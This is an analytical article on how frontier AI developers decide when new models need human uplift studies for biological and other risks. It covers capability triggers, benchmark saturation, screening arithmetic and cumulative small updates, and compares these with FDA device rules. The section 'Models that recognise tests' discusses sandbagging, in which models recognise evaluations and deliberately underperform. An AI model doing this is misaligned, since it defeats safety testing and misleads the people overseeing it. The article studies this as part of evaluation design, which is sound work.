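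The dispute over Mythos 5.2 concerned automated AI research, for which Anthropic's threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28). The estimate was for a newer internal model, but Mowshowitz argued that the two models were similar enough that Anthropic couldn't confidently place Mythos 5.2 below the threshold.

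Anthropic said in the system card that the model did not double its progress. The day after the release, it disclosed in an investor filing that it had determined that it met the threshold. It explained that the policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, and that it had based the decision on future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the system card would not have known that Anthropic was about to announce that it had met the threshold.

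### How often human studies accompany releases

The table summarises releases by Anthropic and OpenAI that show the main approaches. "None reported" means only that the developer has not described a new study of that model.

| Release | Did the developer see a large advance? | Main automated tests | New uplift study | Earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | No, "not a frontier model" | Standard safety tests, described a month later | None reported | Safety work on GPT-4o; comparison with o3 |
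| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Yes for Opus 4; a smaller one for Sonnet 4 | Virology, laboratory protocols, weapons knowledge, DNA screening | Yes, with 8–10 people per group | Sonnet 3.7's results, for comparison |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | No, but a small step near a threshold | Virology, laboratory troubleshooting, weapons-related questions | The decision did not depend on one | Results of earlier models close to the threshold |
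| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | No, "incremental" | Virology, laboratory protocols, computational biology, DNA screening | No | Opus 4's trial, red-teaming and outside tests |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Yes; Anthropic used it as a mark for later models | Virology, laboratory protocols, computational biology, DNA screening | Yes, 10 people with the model and 11 without | Tests developed for earlier models |
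| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Yes, "significantly more capable" | Virology, DNA screening, design of genetic sequences | Yes, 12 people with the model and 6 without | The latest Risk Report; the Opus 4.5 trial |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Yes, especially in cybersecurity | Four tests of laboratory skills and six of biological design | None reported | Unnamed laboratory uplift studies |
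| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Yes, beyond Anthropic's previous best | Cybersecurity and AI research, among others | An exercise with teams, using estimates of time saved | Opus 5.5's results, for comparison |

The three controlled trials in the table came five or six months apart, and each accompanied a model that Anthropic considered a substantial advance. None took place in a laboratory. Anthropic has paid for longer studies of practical skills, but it did not wait for their results before making these decisions.

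The trials also had limited effect on the companies' decisions. The Opus 4 trial contributed to a decision to add safeguards, although the virology tests and expert reviews also supported that decision. By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic planned to apply strong safeguards against known weapons regardless of the trial's results. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent without proof that it had crossed the threshold. Developers have used human studies as one piece of evidence among many, and have not delayed a release for a large one.

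Outsiders can't tell how many uplift studies developers have run, because companies can keep them private. When OpenAI explained its biology decision for Astra, it didn't say which laboratory studies it relied on, which models they tested or what they found. Readers therefore can't judge whether those results still apply to Astra, which was released in September 2026. If the studies tested much weaker models, they may reveal little about it.

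Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of where a model helps with a weapon could help an attacker. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic says it withholds some sensitive thresholds and results but shares the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks and shares only high-level results with the company.

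That reason doesn't apply to everything the developers omitted. Anthropic could have published its estimate of Opus 4.1's gain in effective compute without helping anyone build a weapon, and OpenAI could safely say which models its earlier laboratory studies used and how many people took part. Those details would let outsiders check whether an update was small and whether the old evidence still applied.

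## Can cheap tests show when a full study is due?

Cheap tests can show that a weak model doesn't need a full study, but they help much less in deciding which strong models do. If a model fails at something every attacker would need, its developer can usually skip the full study. As of 2026, the best models fail few of these tests, so developers have to judge from the size and kind of each improvement whether an update needs a closer look.

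### How a score becomes a multiple of computation

Anthropic's old 4x rule measured progress in effective compute, which expresses an improvement as the extra training computation that would have produced it. To use this measure, a developer first builds a scaling curve by training several models with the same method but increasing amounts of computation, and recording how their scores rise.

Suppose each tenfold increase in computation adds 10 points on a science test. The developer's current model scores 60 and the next one scores 66. The gain in effective compute is

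K = 10^((66 − 60) / 10) = 10^0.6 ≈ 4

so the new model counts as a 4x advance. If the developer used only twice as much computation to train it, better training methods account for the other factor of two.

Small errors in the score make a large difference to the multiple. If the 6-point gain is uncertain by 2 points either way, the true multiple could be anywhere from 2.5x to 6.3x, so the developer can't be sure whether the model has met a 4x trigger. The result also depends on the choice of test. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets from relevant areas such as coding and science. A model could gain 4x on that mix while gaining much more or much less in virology.

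Pretraining loss, a closely related measure, shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. He proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure. Its main advantage for timing is that developers can track it during training, before a model is ready for ordinary tests. The Frontier Model Forum suggests also measuring it on scientific or technical text.

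Loss has recently fallen much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that. If OpenAI had reassessed its models after every drop of 0.05, it would have done so about every 27 months in the first period and every four months in the second.

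But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out. Most updates come from post-training, so a trigger based only on loss would miss most of them.

### Combined indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges the results of many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b with this formula:

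score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. This lets them compare two models that nobody has tested on the same benchmark.

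GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of 17% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 0.5 and the same slope, it predicts 98.8% and 99.98%. The advance barely shows on the easier benchmark, so an index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

The published index uses a different scale, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A frontier developer that reassessed its models after every 7-point gain would therefore do so about twice a year.

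If the trigger were much smaller, noise would often set it off. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out about two weeks earlier, scores 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. These intervals overlap, so a gap of two or three points isn't good evidence of a real advance.

For biological risk, the more serious problem is the choice of benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* lists five groups of benchmarks: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. A model that became much better only at troubleshooting virology experiments would score hardly any higher on the index. Ho and colleagues accept that no single number can fully describe a model. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than they predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves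 images.

### Tests of dangerous skills and comparison with earlier models

A more direct approach is to test the dangerous skill itself and decide beforehand what score will trigger more work. Anthropic's warning level of 0.80 on a long virology task is one example. The Frontier Model Forum describes PhD-level performance as a natural place to set the level, because a novice who has the model's help but still falls well short of an expert probably hasn't overcome the bottleneck. Developers can also use results from human trials to set the level, and add a margin for uncertainty.

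In a relative capability assessment, the developer runs the same tests on the new model and on one it has already assessed. If the new model does better, the Forum says the need for further work depends mainly on how close the model may be to a dangerous threshold and how well the tests predict what people could do with it. If the warning level is 80%, a rise from 30% to 35% may not matter, but a rise from 74% to 79% should, because measurement error could mean the model's true score is already above 80%.

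The comparison is fair only if the developer gives both models equally good prompts and checks that neither was trained on the answers. The developer also has to separate refusal from inability, because a new version that refuses more virology questions may score lower even if it could answer more of them correctly.

Such comparisons miss some new abilities. The Forum recommends that experts separately consider whether a new ability, such as operating a computer, would remove an obstacle for an attacker. A model that could follow live video of someone's laboratory work might warrant a full assessment even if its benchmark scores were ordinary.

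| Signal | What the developer compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | The new model's performance with a scaling curve | Gains from post-training, if the developer measures only the pretrained model |
| Combined index | Overall results on many general benchmarks | A large gain in one narrow skill |
| Test of a dangerous skill | The model's score with a level set in advance | Skills the test doesn't cover |
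| Relative capability assessment | The new model's scores with those of an earlier model | New kinds of ability, and mistakes in the earlier assessment |

### When the signals disagree

These signals can differ widely, as they did for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. But Ho and colleagues put even the earlier GPT-5 more than one unit above GPT-4, which is nearly two years of progress at the rate they estimate for the best models. A developer that looked only at loss would have had little reason to reassess its models in that time.

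The main explanation is that OpenAI had improved its models through post-training and taught them to reason at length before answering. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its loss. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into units between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the comparison.

How a developer runs a test can matter as much as what the test covers. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked for faster progress after reasoning models appeared and found no sign of it in one of its four measures. That measure came from a programming benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent training may not have prepared models for those conditions. An attacker wouldn't face the same limits, so a developer using such a test could miss a gain that matters.

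When signals disagree, the cautious rule is to investigate if any one of them shows a large advance. This catches more of the dangerous updates but leads to more unnecessary studies.

### The arithmetic of two-stage testing

Suppose a developer makes ten updates, one of which crosses a dangerous threshold. The developer runs a cheap test on all ten and a full study on those the test flags. The cheap test flags 90% of updates that cross the threshold and 30% of those that don't.

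The expected number of full studies is

(1 × 0.9) + (9 × 0.3) = 3.6

and there is a 10% chance of missing the crossing. The developer avoids more than six studies in ten. At the $1.9 million that the Active Site trial cost, it would expect to spend about $6.8 million instead of $19 million.

Three-quarters of the studies would find no crossing, since only 0.9 of the expected 3.6 involve the dangerous update. The cheap test is still worth keeping, because a flag raises an update's chance of being the dangerous one from 10% to 25%, and a clear result lowers it to about 1.6%.

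Suppose the developer adds a second cheap test that is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, and runs a full study if either test flags an update. The developer would then catch 99% of true crossings but also flag 51% of the other updates, and the expected number of full studies would rise to about 5.6.

| Screening rule | Expected full studies | Chance that screening misses the crossing |
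|---|---|---|
| One cheap test | 3.6 | 10% |
| Either of two independent cheap tests | 5.6 | 1% |
| Every model flagged | 10 | 0% |

The second test is worth using if missing the crossing would cost more than about 22 times as much as a full study, or $42 million at Active Site's price. A missed crossing would reach that threshold if it raised the chance of a $100 billion attack by about 1 in 2,400. On cost alone, developers should therefore accept many false alarms, though skilled staff are a tighter limit than money. Two real tests would share some blind spots, so the second would help less than this calculation suggests.

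The full study can miss the crossing too. If the screening test catches 90% of true crossings and the full study has 80% power, the two stages together catch only 72%. With 95% power, they catch about 86%. A developer with a good screening test and a weak full study may therefore overestimate its chance of catching a crossing.

The 90% and 30% in this example are assumptions, and nobody has good estimates of the real figures. Measuring how often a cheap test catches a true crossing would take full studies of many models known to have crossed, but a developer crosses each threshold only once. If it studies only the models its test flags, it will never find out which ones the test missed. Occasionally studying a model the test did not flag would help, but it would be hard to justify to a team already short of staff.

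SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* proposes a more practical way to check cheap tests. Researchers would look for benchmark results that rise and fall with uplift, much as vaccine researchers use antibody levels to estimate protection. If transcripts from a human trial showed that a model failed to warn participants about a common laboratory mistake, for example, researchers could turn that failure into a test question for every later model. The reanalysis of the Active Site transcripts was a step in this direction. Such questions can't measure how many more people would succeed, but they are more closely tied to real failures than most biology questions.

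### When every model passes

A cheap test can help choose which models to study only if some of them fail it. Once every model passes, the developer in the example flags all ten updates and needs ten full studies. The screening won't miss the crossing, but it no longer saves any work. If the developer can afford only three or four studies, it has to choose the updates some other way.

Biology benchmarks had largely reached this point by mid-2025. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that models had gone from mostly below expert level in early 2023 to clearly above it on most public biology benchmarks. Of the three benchmarks that developers used most, only SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, still left much room for higher scores. Expert virologists with internet access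 averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and models had already passed that level.

More recent results are similar. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the warning level on three laboratory tests, but OpenAI thinks two of them may now be too easy.

A saturated benchmark can also cause the opposite error. If an old model scores 97% and a new one 98%, a developer comparing them may conclude that little has changed, even if the new model is far more capable. The benchmark therefore flags every model if the trigger is a preset score, but almost none if the trigger is a large gain over an earlier model.

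Even difficult tests become imprecise as models approach the top score. METR estimates the length of programming task, measured by how long it would take a human, that a model can complete about half the time. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to set a firm upper limit. The interval was consistent with either a small advance or a very large one. METR was still having this kind of trouble in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

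The usual remedy is to write harder questions. SecureBio says that a benchmark typically lasts for a few generations of models, and that researchers can keep a continuous record by running the old and new benchmarks on some of the same models. It estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that running it on another model costs a fraction of that. Researchers may also be able to learn more from old questions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines transcripts of correct answers to questions that no longer separate the models, so it can compare models on more than whether they answered correctly.

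Harder questions aren't necessarily better measures of uplift, though. A question that most virologists get wrong may distinguish two frontier models very well but have little to do with why a novice's cell cultures keep dying.

### High scores and modest uplift

The Active Site trial found no significant difference between novices with and without model access in how many completed the core laboratory tasks, even though models were already beating experts on most biology benchmarks. A developer that treated benchmark scores as a measure of uplift would have expected a much larger effect, as the forecasters did.

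Ho and Berg had suggested reasons for such a gap shortly before the trial began. In one popular benchmark, models have to find errors that the designers inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Written questions also can't test physical skill, and most benchmarks don't account for the difficulty of getting a laboratory and materials. For these reasons, Ho and Berg considered good scores highly ambiguous, but they still thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

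The gap also appears in software. METR's *Notes* (2026) includes a study of code that AI agents wrote for a well-known software benchmark. The code passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of it.

A developer can't correct for this by assuming that real uplift is a fixed fraction of the benchmark result. The gap depends on the task, the user and the model, and it may already have narrowed, since newer models give better laboratory advice than those in the Active Site trial. Scores on a saturated benchmark might hardly change even as the model becomes much more helpful to users.

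### Models that recognise tests

Cheap tests also depend on the model doing its best. A model might recognise a test and deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. SecureBio describes this as an increasingly relevant problem that nobody has conclusively solved. Developers have an incentive to make the problem worse, because a low score on a dangerous skill means fewer restrictions on their product.

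There is good evidence that models are getting better at recognising tests. In METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor report on 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. These models therefore have more of the knowledge they would need to underperform selectively on capability tests, but the result doesn't show that they did so. OpenAI expects models to become more aware of testing.

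In the ten-update example, suppose sandbagging reduced the test's chance of catching a true crossing from 90% to 60%. The chance of missing it would rise from 10% to 40%, but the expected number of studies would fall only from 3.6 to 3.3, so the developer could not detect the problem from the number of flags.

Developers can look for inconsistencies in a model's test results. If a model improves greatly in general biology but gets worse at virology, they should find out why before accepting the lower score. The Frontier Model Forum says unexpectedly low results may justify more thorough testing, just as a sudden jump would. It also recommends testing versions with fewer safety restrictions, sometimes after extra training in the skill of concern. Such versions mainly reduce refusals, but the extra training may also bring out abilities the model had not shown.

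Pretraining loss is probably harder for a model to manipulate, because developers measure it before the later stages of training. But a company could still make its loss look better or worse by choosing which test data to use. A model that hides its ability in a benchmark could also do so in an uplift study by giving participants bad advice, which researchers might mistake for a lack of knowledge.

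### Is a study still useful once safeguards are in place?

Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards in 2025 without proof that their models had crossed the relevant threshold. A developer in that position may gain little from a study of the same threshold, because the result can't change its decision if it would keep the safeguards either way. A reader commenting on SecureBio's article went further, arguing that if one model has shown uplift, its successor presumably would too, so the remaining question is whether the safeguards work.

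This argument is largely right for a developer's main releases. The money for another trial with novices might be better spent on trying to break the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum also describes an intermediate option, in which a developer continues its assessment during a limited release, with safeguards strong enough for any plausible result.

The first reply is that there is usually a higher threshold. When Anthropic upgraded a model's safeguards under its 2025 policy, it also had to do a follow-up assessment to check that the model didn't need the next level of safeguards. This is a good reason to do more research, but not to repeat the same study with novices.

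Another reply is that a full study might show that a developer could safely relax its restrictions. Filters that stop an attacker can also block a vaccine researcher. *STREAM (ChemBio)* makes the general point that good evidence helps governments and others avoid too much caution as well as too little. But showing that restrictions are unnecessary would take a large trial. Suppose 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, as in the Active Site trial, and the model makes no difference. Ruling out even a doubling of that rate would take about 175 people per group, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% test. The developer might already have a better model by the time the results came out. The case for a study is stronger for a small or distilled model that the developer expects to keep in use for a long time.

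The best reply is that other people can use the results. One company's filters don't protect anyone from a similar model whose weights are public, and a trial can give governments some idea of what to expect when such a model appears. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that evaluation results can give others time to prepare safeguards and develop defensive technologies. Researchers also need evidence from trials to find out which cheap tests predict uplift. Trials can also help the developer judge how strong its safeguards need to be. An occasional filter failure is less dangerous if the unrestricted model helps novices only slightly than if it makes them five times as likely to succeed.

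Most of these benefits go to governments, researchers and rival companies, but the developer running the trial pays for it. Governments or groups of developers therefore have a reason to fund some uplift studies, because a single company may reasonably decide it has nothing more to learn about a threshold it already treats its models as having crossed.

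## Can small updates add up to uplift that nobody has measured?

Small updates can add up to a large advance without triggering a new study if the developer compares each one only with the release before it. Suppose a developer fully assesses a model and then releases five updates, each with a 1.4x gain in effective compute (progress expressed as a multiple of training computation). Its policy calls for another full assessment after a 4x gain.

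| Update | Gain over the previous release | Total gain since the last full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| 2 | 1.4x | 2.0x |
| 3 | 1.4x | 2.7x |
| 4 | 1.4x | 3.8x |
| 5 | 1.4x | 5.4x |

If the developer compares each update with the previous release, it measures a 1.4x gain every time and never reaches the 4x trigger. It could release ten updates, for a total gain of 29x, without a full assessment. If it compares each update with the last fully assessed model instead, the measured gain is just short of the trigger after the fourth update and passes it at the fifth.

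Even a developer that studies people after every update could miss uplift that builds up gradually. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with the original model and each update raises that by 3 percentage points, so 25% succeed after the fifth. With 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, detecting the first 3-point rise would take nearly 1,800 people per group, while detecting the whole rise from 10% to 25% would take about 100. If the developer ran modest trials comparing each version with the last, it could find no significant difference five times in a row, although the success rate had more than doubled.

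Real progress is unlikely to be so even. Uplift might stay flat for several updates and then jump when the model stops making a mistake that had been ruining most novices' experiments. No public evidence shows that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold through a series of unstudied updates, but that possibility was part of OpenAI's reason for treating ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology.

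### Choosing the reference model

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both used rules that count small gains cumulatively. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic compared a model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, so it would have had to assess the fifth update in the example. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind similarly looks for material changes after post-training runs, measured from the last checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that had a critical capability assessment.

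After a material gain, Google DeepMind must repeat that assessment only if it believes the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. This saves work on models far below any danger level, but it also means that a total gain of 5.4x wouldn't automatically lead to a full assessment.

Small gains have less chance to accumulate under Anthropic's current policy. Since version 3.3, the reference models have included every model whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed. But if Anthropic published such an analysis with each of the five updates, the reference would move forward each time, and Anthropic would in effect compare each update with the previous release. The regular Risk Reports reduce this problem because they also cover small updates that are still in use.

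OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't specify a reference model to compare updates with. Its general rule doesn't require one, because the rule depends on how close a model is to a danger threshold, however many updates it took to get there. But the framework also covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and an increase has to be measured from some earlier model. Suppose OpenAI finds that model A is below the High threshold, fine-tunes it into B, and later fine-tunes B into C. C might be a significant advance on A but not on B, so whether this provision covers C depends on which of the two OpenAI compares it with.

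OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with European and Californian law, gives a reference point for judging change. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed since the last update". Because the comparison is with the last update, small changes accumulate from one report to the next. However, this rule is looser than the one OpenAI signed in the European code of practice, where the corresponding exception doesn't include the word "materially". The framework is a public summary, and the full version may be stricter.

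The code, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, lets a developer skip outside evaluations for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but leaves unclear whether the new model can then serve as the next reference. Suppose each new model may score 1 point above its reference, and a tenfold increase in training computation is worth 10 points. Ten successive models could then gain the equivalent of that tenfold increase without an outside evaluation if each can serve as the reference for the next, but only 1 point in total if the reference stays fixed.

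| Rule | What the developer compares an update with | Do small gains accumulate? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | The last model to have a comprehensive assessment | Yes |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | All models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed | Only until the next published analysis |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | The last checkpoint to have a critical capability assessment | Yes, but a large total doesn't always lead to a new assessment |
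| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | No named model | Unclear for incremental updates |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | The model at the last update of its Model Report | Yes, if OpenAI considers the total material |
| EU code, "similarly safe or safer" rule | A safe reference model | Depends on whether an excused model can become the reference |

All these rules compare a new model with the last one the developer assessed, but that assessment may not have involved any human participants. In the example, the developer could assess the fifth update with automated tests, reset the count to zero and release five more. It would have followed its policy, yet its newest model would be 29x ahead of the last one it had studied with human participants. To prevent this, a developer needs to keep a second count that only an uplift study can reset.

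### What the right reference model doesn't solve

A 4x trigger works only if the assessed model was at least 4x below the danger threshold. Suppose it was only 2x below, and the developer releases an update every six weeks. The third update, in week 18, would cross the threshold, but the total gain wouldn't reach 4x until the fifth, in week 30. Anthropic's 2025 policy would have called for an assessment at six months, about eight weeks after the crossing, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer had stepped in earlier.

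Google DeepMind deals with this more directly through its alert thresholds. If progress speeds up and the gap between an alert threshold and the danger level no longer looks wide enough, Google may test more often or adjust the threshold.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 document, argues for such a buffer. Safety decisions depend on the most a model can do, but a test result is only a lower bound on that. The developer can estimate the upper limit by adding an allowance for better elicitation to the test result. OpenAI's 2025 framework didn't mention such an allowance. In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI says it incorporates "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't give their size.

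A general score can also hide a large gain in one dangerous skill. Suppose virology makes up a tenth of the developer's test, and a tenfold increase in computation again adds 10 points to the total. If an update raises the virology score by 20 points and changes nothing else, the total rises by 2 points, equivalent to only 1.6x more computation. The virology score would have to rise by 60 points to set off a 4x trigger. This is a particular concern with Google DeepMind's checks for material change, which draw on general benchmarks. The company may add lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't promise to do so every time.

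Measurement error means that when the trigger fires depends partly on chance. On the same scale, 1.4x corresponds to about 1.5 points and 4x to about 6 points. If a comparison between two models has a 95% margin of 2 points either way, the trigger has a 43% chance of firing at the fourth update, when the true total is just under 4x, and a 10% chance of not firing at the fifth. A cautious developer could act on the top of the error range instead of the central estimate. The trigger would then usually fire by the third update, so the developer would need to run assessments more often.

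Measurement error is also a good reason to compare each update directly with the assessed model. If the developer instead adds up five comparisons between successive releases, their errors accumulate, and the margin of error grows from 2 points to about 4.5.

### Why Anthropic counted some improvements by the calendar

Better prompts and tools can make a model more useful without changing its weights. Anthropic's measure of effective compute would not have captured such improvements, so the company's 2025 policy measured them by the number of months elapsed instead.

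A fixed schedule for uplift studies is crude because it treats six months in which the tools hardly changed the same as six months in which the model gained the use of laboratory software. But it doesn't depend on the developer noticing improvements. This matters because outsiders also find better ways to use a model, and they don't announce them as updates.

A developer can measure some of these improvements by testing the old model again with new tools. Suppose the assessed model originally scored 60 and now scores 63 with the latest tools, while the new model scores 66 with those same tools. The gap of 3 points, or 2x, between the two models is the right measure of how much the training helped. But the total change since the assessment is 6 points, or 4x, because the developer assessed the old model without the new tools. A rule about accumulated gains should use the larger figure.

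Even this captures only the tools that exist today, so Anthropic's comprehensive assessments had to allow for future improvements that a moderately resourced group could make. They also had to allow for someone stealing the model or modifying it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products in the months after testing. Anthropic acknowledged that these effects were very hard to estimate.

Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that an assessment can clear a model only under particular conditions, such as the software around it and whether customers may fine-tune it. He suggests that the developer write those conditions down and test again if they no longer hold. The developer would then retest as soon as it added a major new tool, instead of up to six months later. A gradual improvement in prompting wouldn't trigger a retest, so the developer would still need scheduled tests.

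### Is a trigger based on "unexpected" gains circular?

One objection to OpenAI's 2025 rule for incremental updates is that it is circular, because an unexpected gain is supposed to trigger tests, but OpenAI may not notice the gain until it runs them.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model, and these could measure uplift that builds up over small updates. But they don't help with an update that nobody has yet classified as covered.

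The framework's general rule is a better reply, because OpenAI can judge in advance, from how it trained a model, whether an update has a "plausible chance" of reaching a new threshold. If OpenAI has just given a model a large amount of reinforcement learning on biology problems, it has reason to test that model whatever the general benchmarks show. So the framework as a whole isn't circular. The weakness affects only updates that nobody had reason to worry about, but those are the most likely to accumulate unnoticed.

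The word "unexpectedly" makes this worse, because a developer that correctly predicts five successive gains of 1.4x will never be surprised, even though the gains multiply to 5.4x. A developer that makes no prediction has nothing to compare the result with.

The simplest solution is to run the automated tests on every update, whether or not anyone expects a change. They take days, and OpenAI already has them. Its 2026 governance framework comes closer to this by calling for automated tests before deployment on all models within its scope, which depends on legal definitions rather than on how much a model has improved. But in a separate passage, OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. An update may therefore go untested if OpenAI treats it as a new version of a model it has already covered rather than as a model in its own right.

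The newer governance framework didn't replace the 2025 approach. When publishing it, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as its foundation for managing the most serious risks.

Testing every update would remove the circularity, though a developer that relied on a saturated benchmark could still miss the gain.

### How medical device makers count small changes

American medical device makers have a similar problem, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a clear rule for it. Many devices reach the market through a process called a 510(k), in which the maker shows the FDA that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The maker needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change in its intended use. It can make smaller changes without one.

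The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) advises makers to compare each modified device with the version in their most recent clearance. When the cumulative effect of the changes becomes significant, the maker should submit a new 510(k), even if the latest change was trivial. For example, if a maker adjusts a drug pump's alarm, display and dosing software in three separate releases, it should consider all three changes together at the third release.

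The maker judges this itself, as AI developers do, but it must document the changes that didn't require a new clearance, and FDA investigators can ask to see its records. When it submits a new 510(k), it should also describe earlier small changes that concern anything the original submission would have covered. The FDA therefore eventually learns about many of the changes that the maker had considered too minor to report. The guidance isn't binding, though it is based on a regulation that is.

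Two other features would suit AI well. A significant effect counts whether it is good or bad, so a maker can't avoid a new clearance by pointing out that the device has improved. This matters for AI because improvements are often what make a model dangerous. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) also avoids the circularity in OpenAI's rule, because the duty to test doesn't depend on the maker having already noticed a problem. A maker first judges from the nature of the change whether it could be significant. If the maker decides that it couldn't, it must still run its routine tests, and it should reconsider if any result is unexpected.

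The comparison has limits, though. A pump has an intended use and a written specification, so its maker knows what to check. A general AI model has thousands of uses, and the relevant one here is a use its developer is trying to prevent. Device makers can also usually list their changes and analyse the risk of each. A round of reinforcement learning may change billions of weights at once, and engineers can't tell from those changes whether the model has become better at virology, so the developer has to test for that.

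The reference model is also less reliable in AI, because developers usually assess it themselves, whereas a device maker measures changes from a version that the FDA has cleared. But FDA clearance doesn't rule out gradual drift either. The older device used to show equivalence may have reached the market by comparison with a still older one, so a long series of clearances can end with a device very different from the first. The European code would have the same problem if an excused model could become the next reference.

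The FDA's experience also shows that lowering a trigger can be hard. The agency issued new draft guidance on device changes in 2011, according to the law firm Sidley (2017). Manufacturers objected that it would cause an exponential increase in submissions, and Congress had the agency withdraw the draft in 2012. AI developers could make the same objection more convincingly if every small update required an uplift study, since a study can take far longer than a 510(k) submission. It would be easier to defend a rule that requires developers to record every update but run a study only when the updates add up to a large change.

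### Ways to keep track of small updates

The most useful remedy is a running total. For each update, the developer would record what changed, including tools, and test the new version against both the last model it fully assessed and the last one it studied with people. It would keep a separate total for each danger, so that averaging couldn't hide progress in virology. It would also have to keep the old models usable, along with the tools it tested them with.

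This would take little extra work, because the developer is only repeating automated tests. The developer could publish the totals without revealing anything useful to an attacker. A reader of a system card would then know, for example, that a model was 1.4x ahead of the previous release but 12x ahead of the last one in an uplift study. Regulators could ask for the same figures. If New York's new AI office defines "substantially modified", it could borrow the FDA's rule and have developers measure changes from the last version they fully assessed.

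A running total depends on the accuracy of the tests behind it, so a developer might also limit the number of updates between studies. The limit requires no measurement, so it still works when a benchmark is saturated. If each update brings a gain of at most 1.4x, a limit of four updates keeps the total to about 3.8x. But if each update brings a 2x gain, four of them make 16x. A developer could also get around the limit by combining several small updates into one, and it would have to decide whether a corrected system prompt counts as an update. A limit therefore works best as a backup to the running total.

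The limit also has to suit the kind of study. A developer that releases an update every six weeks would reach a limit of four in about five and a half months. That is enough time for a written trial with a few dozen people, but not for a laboratory trial that takes a year to prepare and run.

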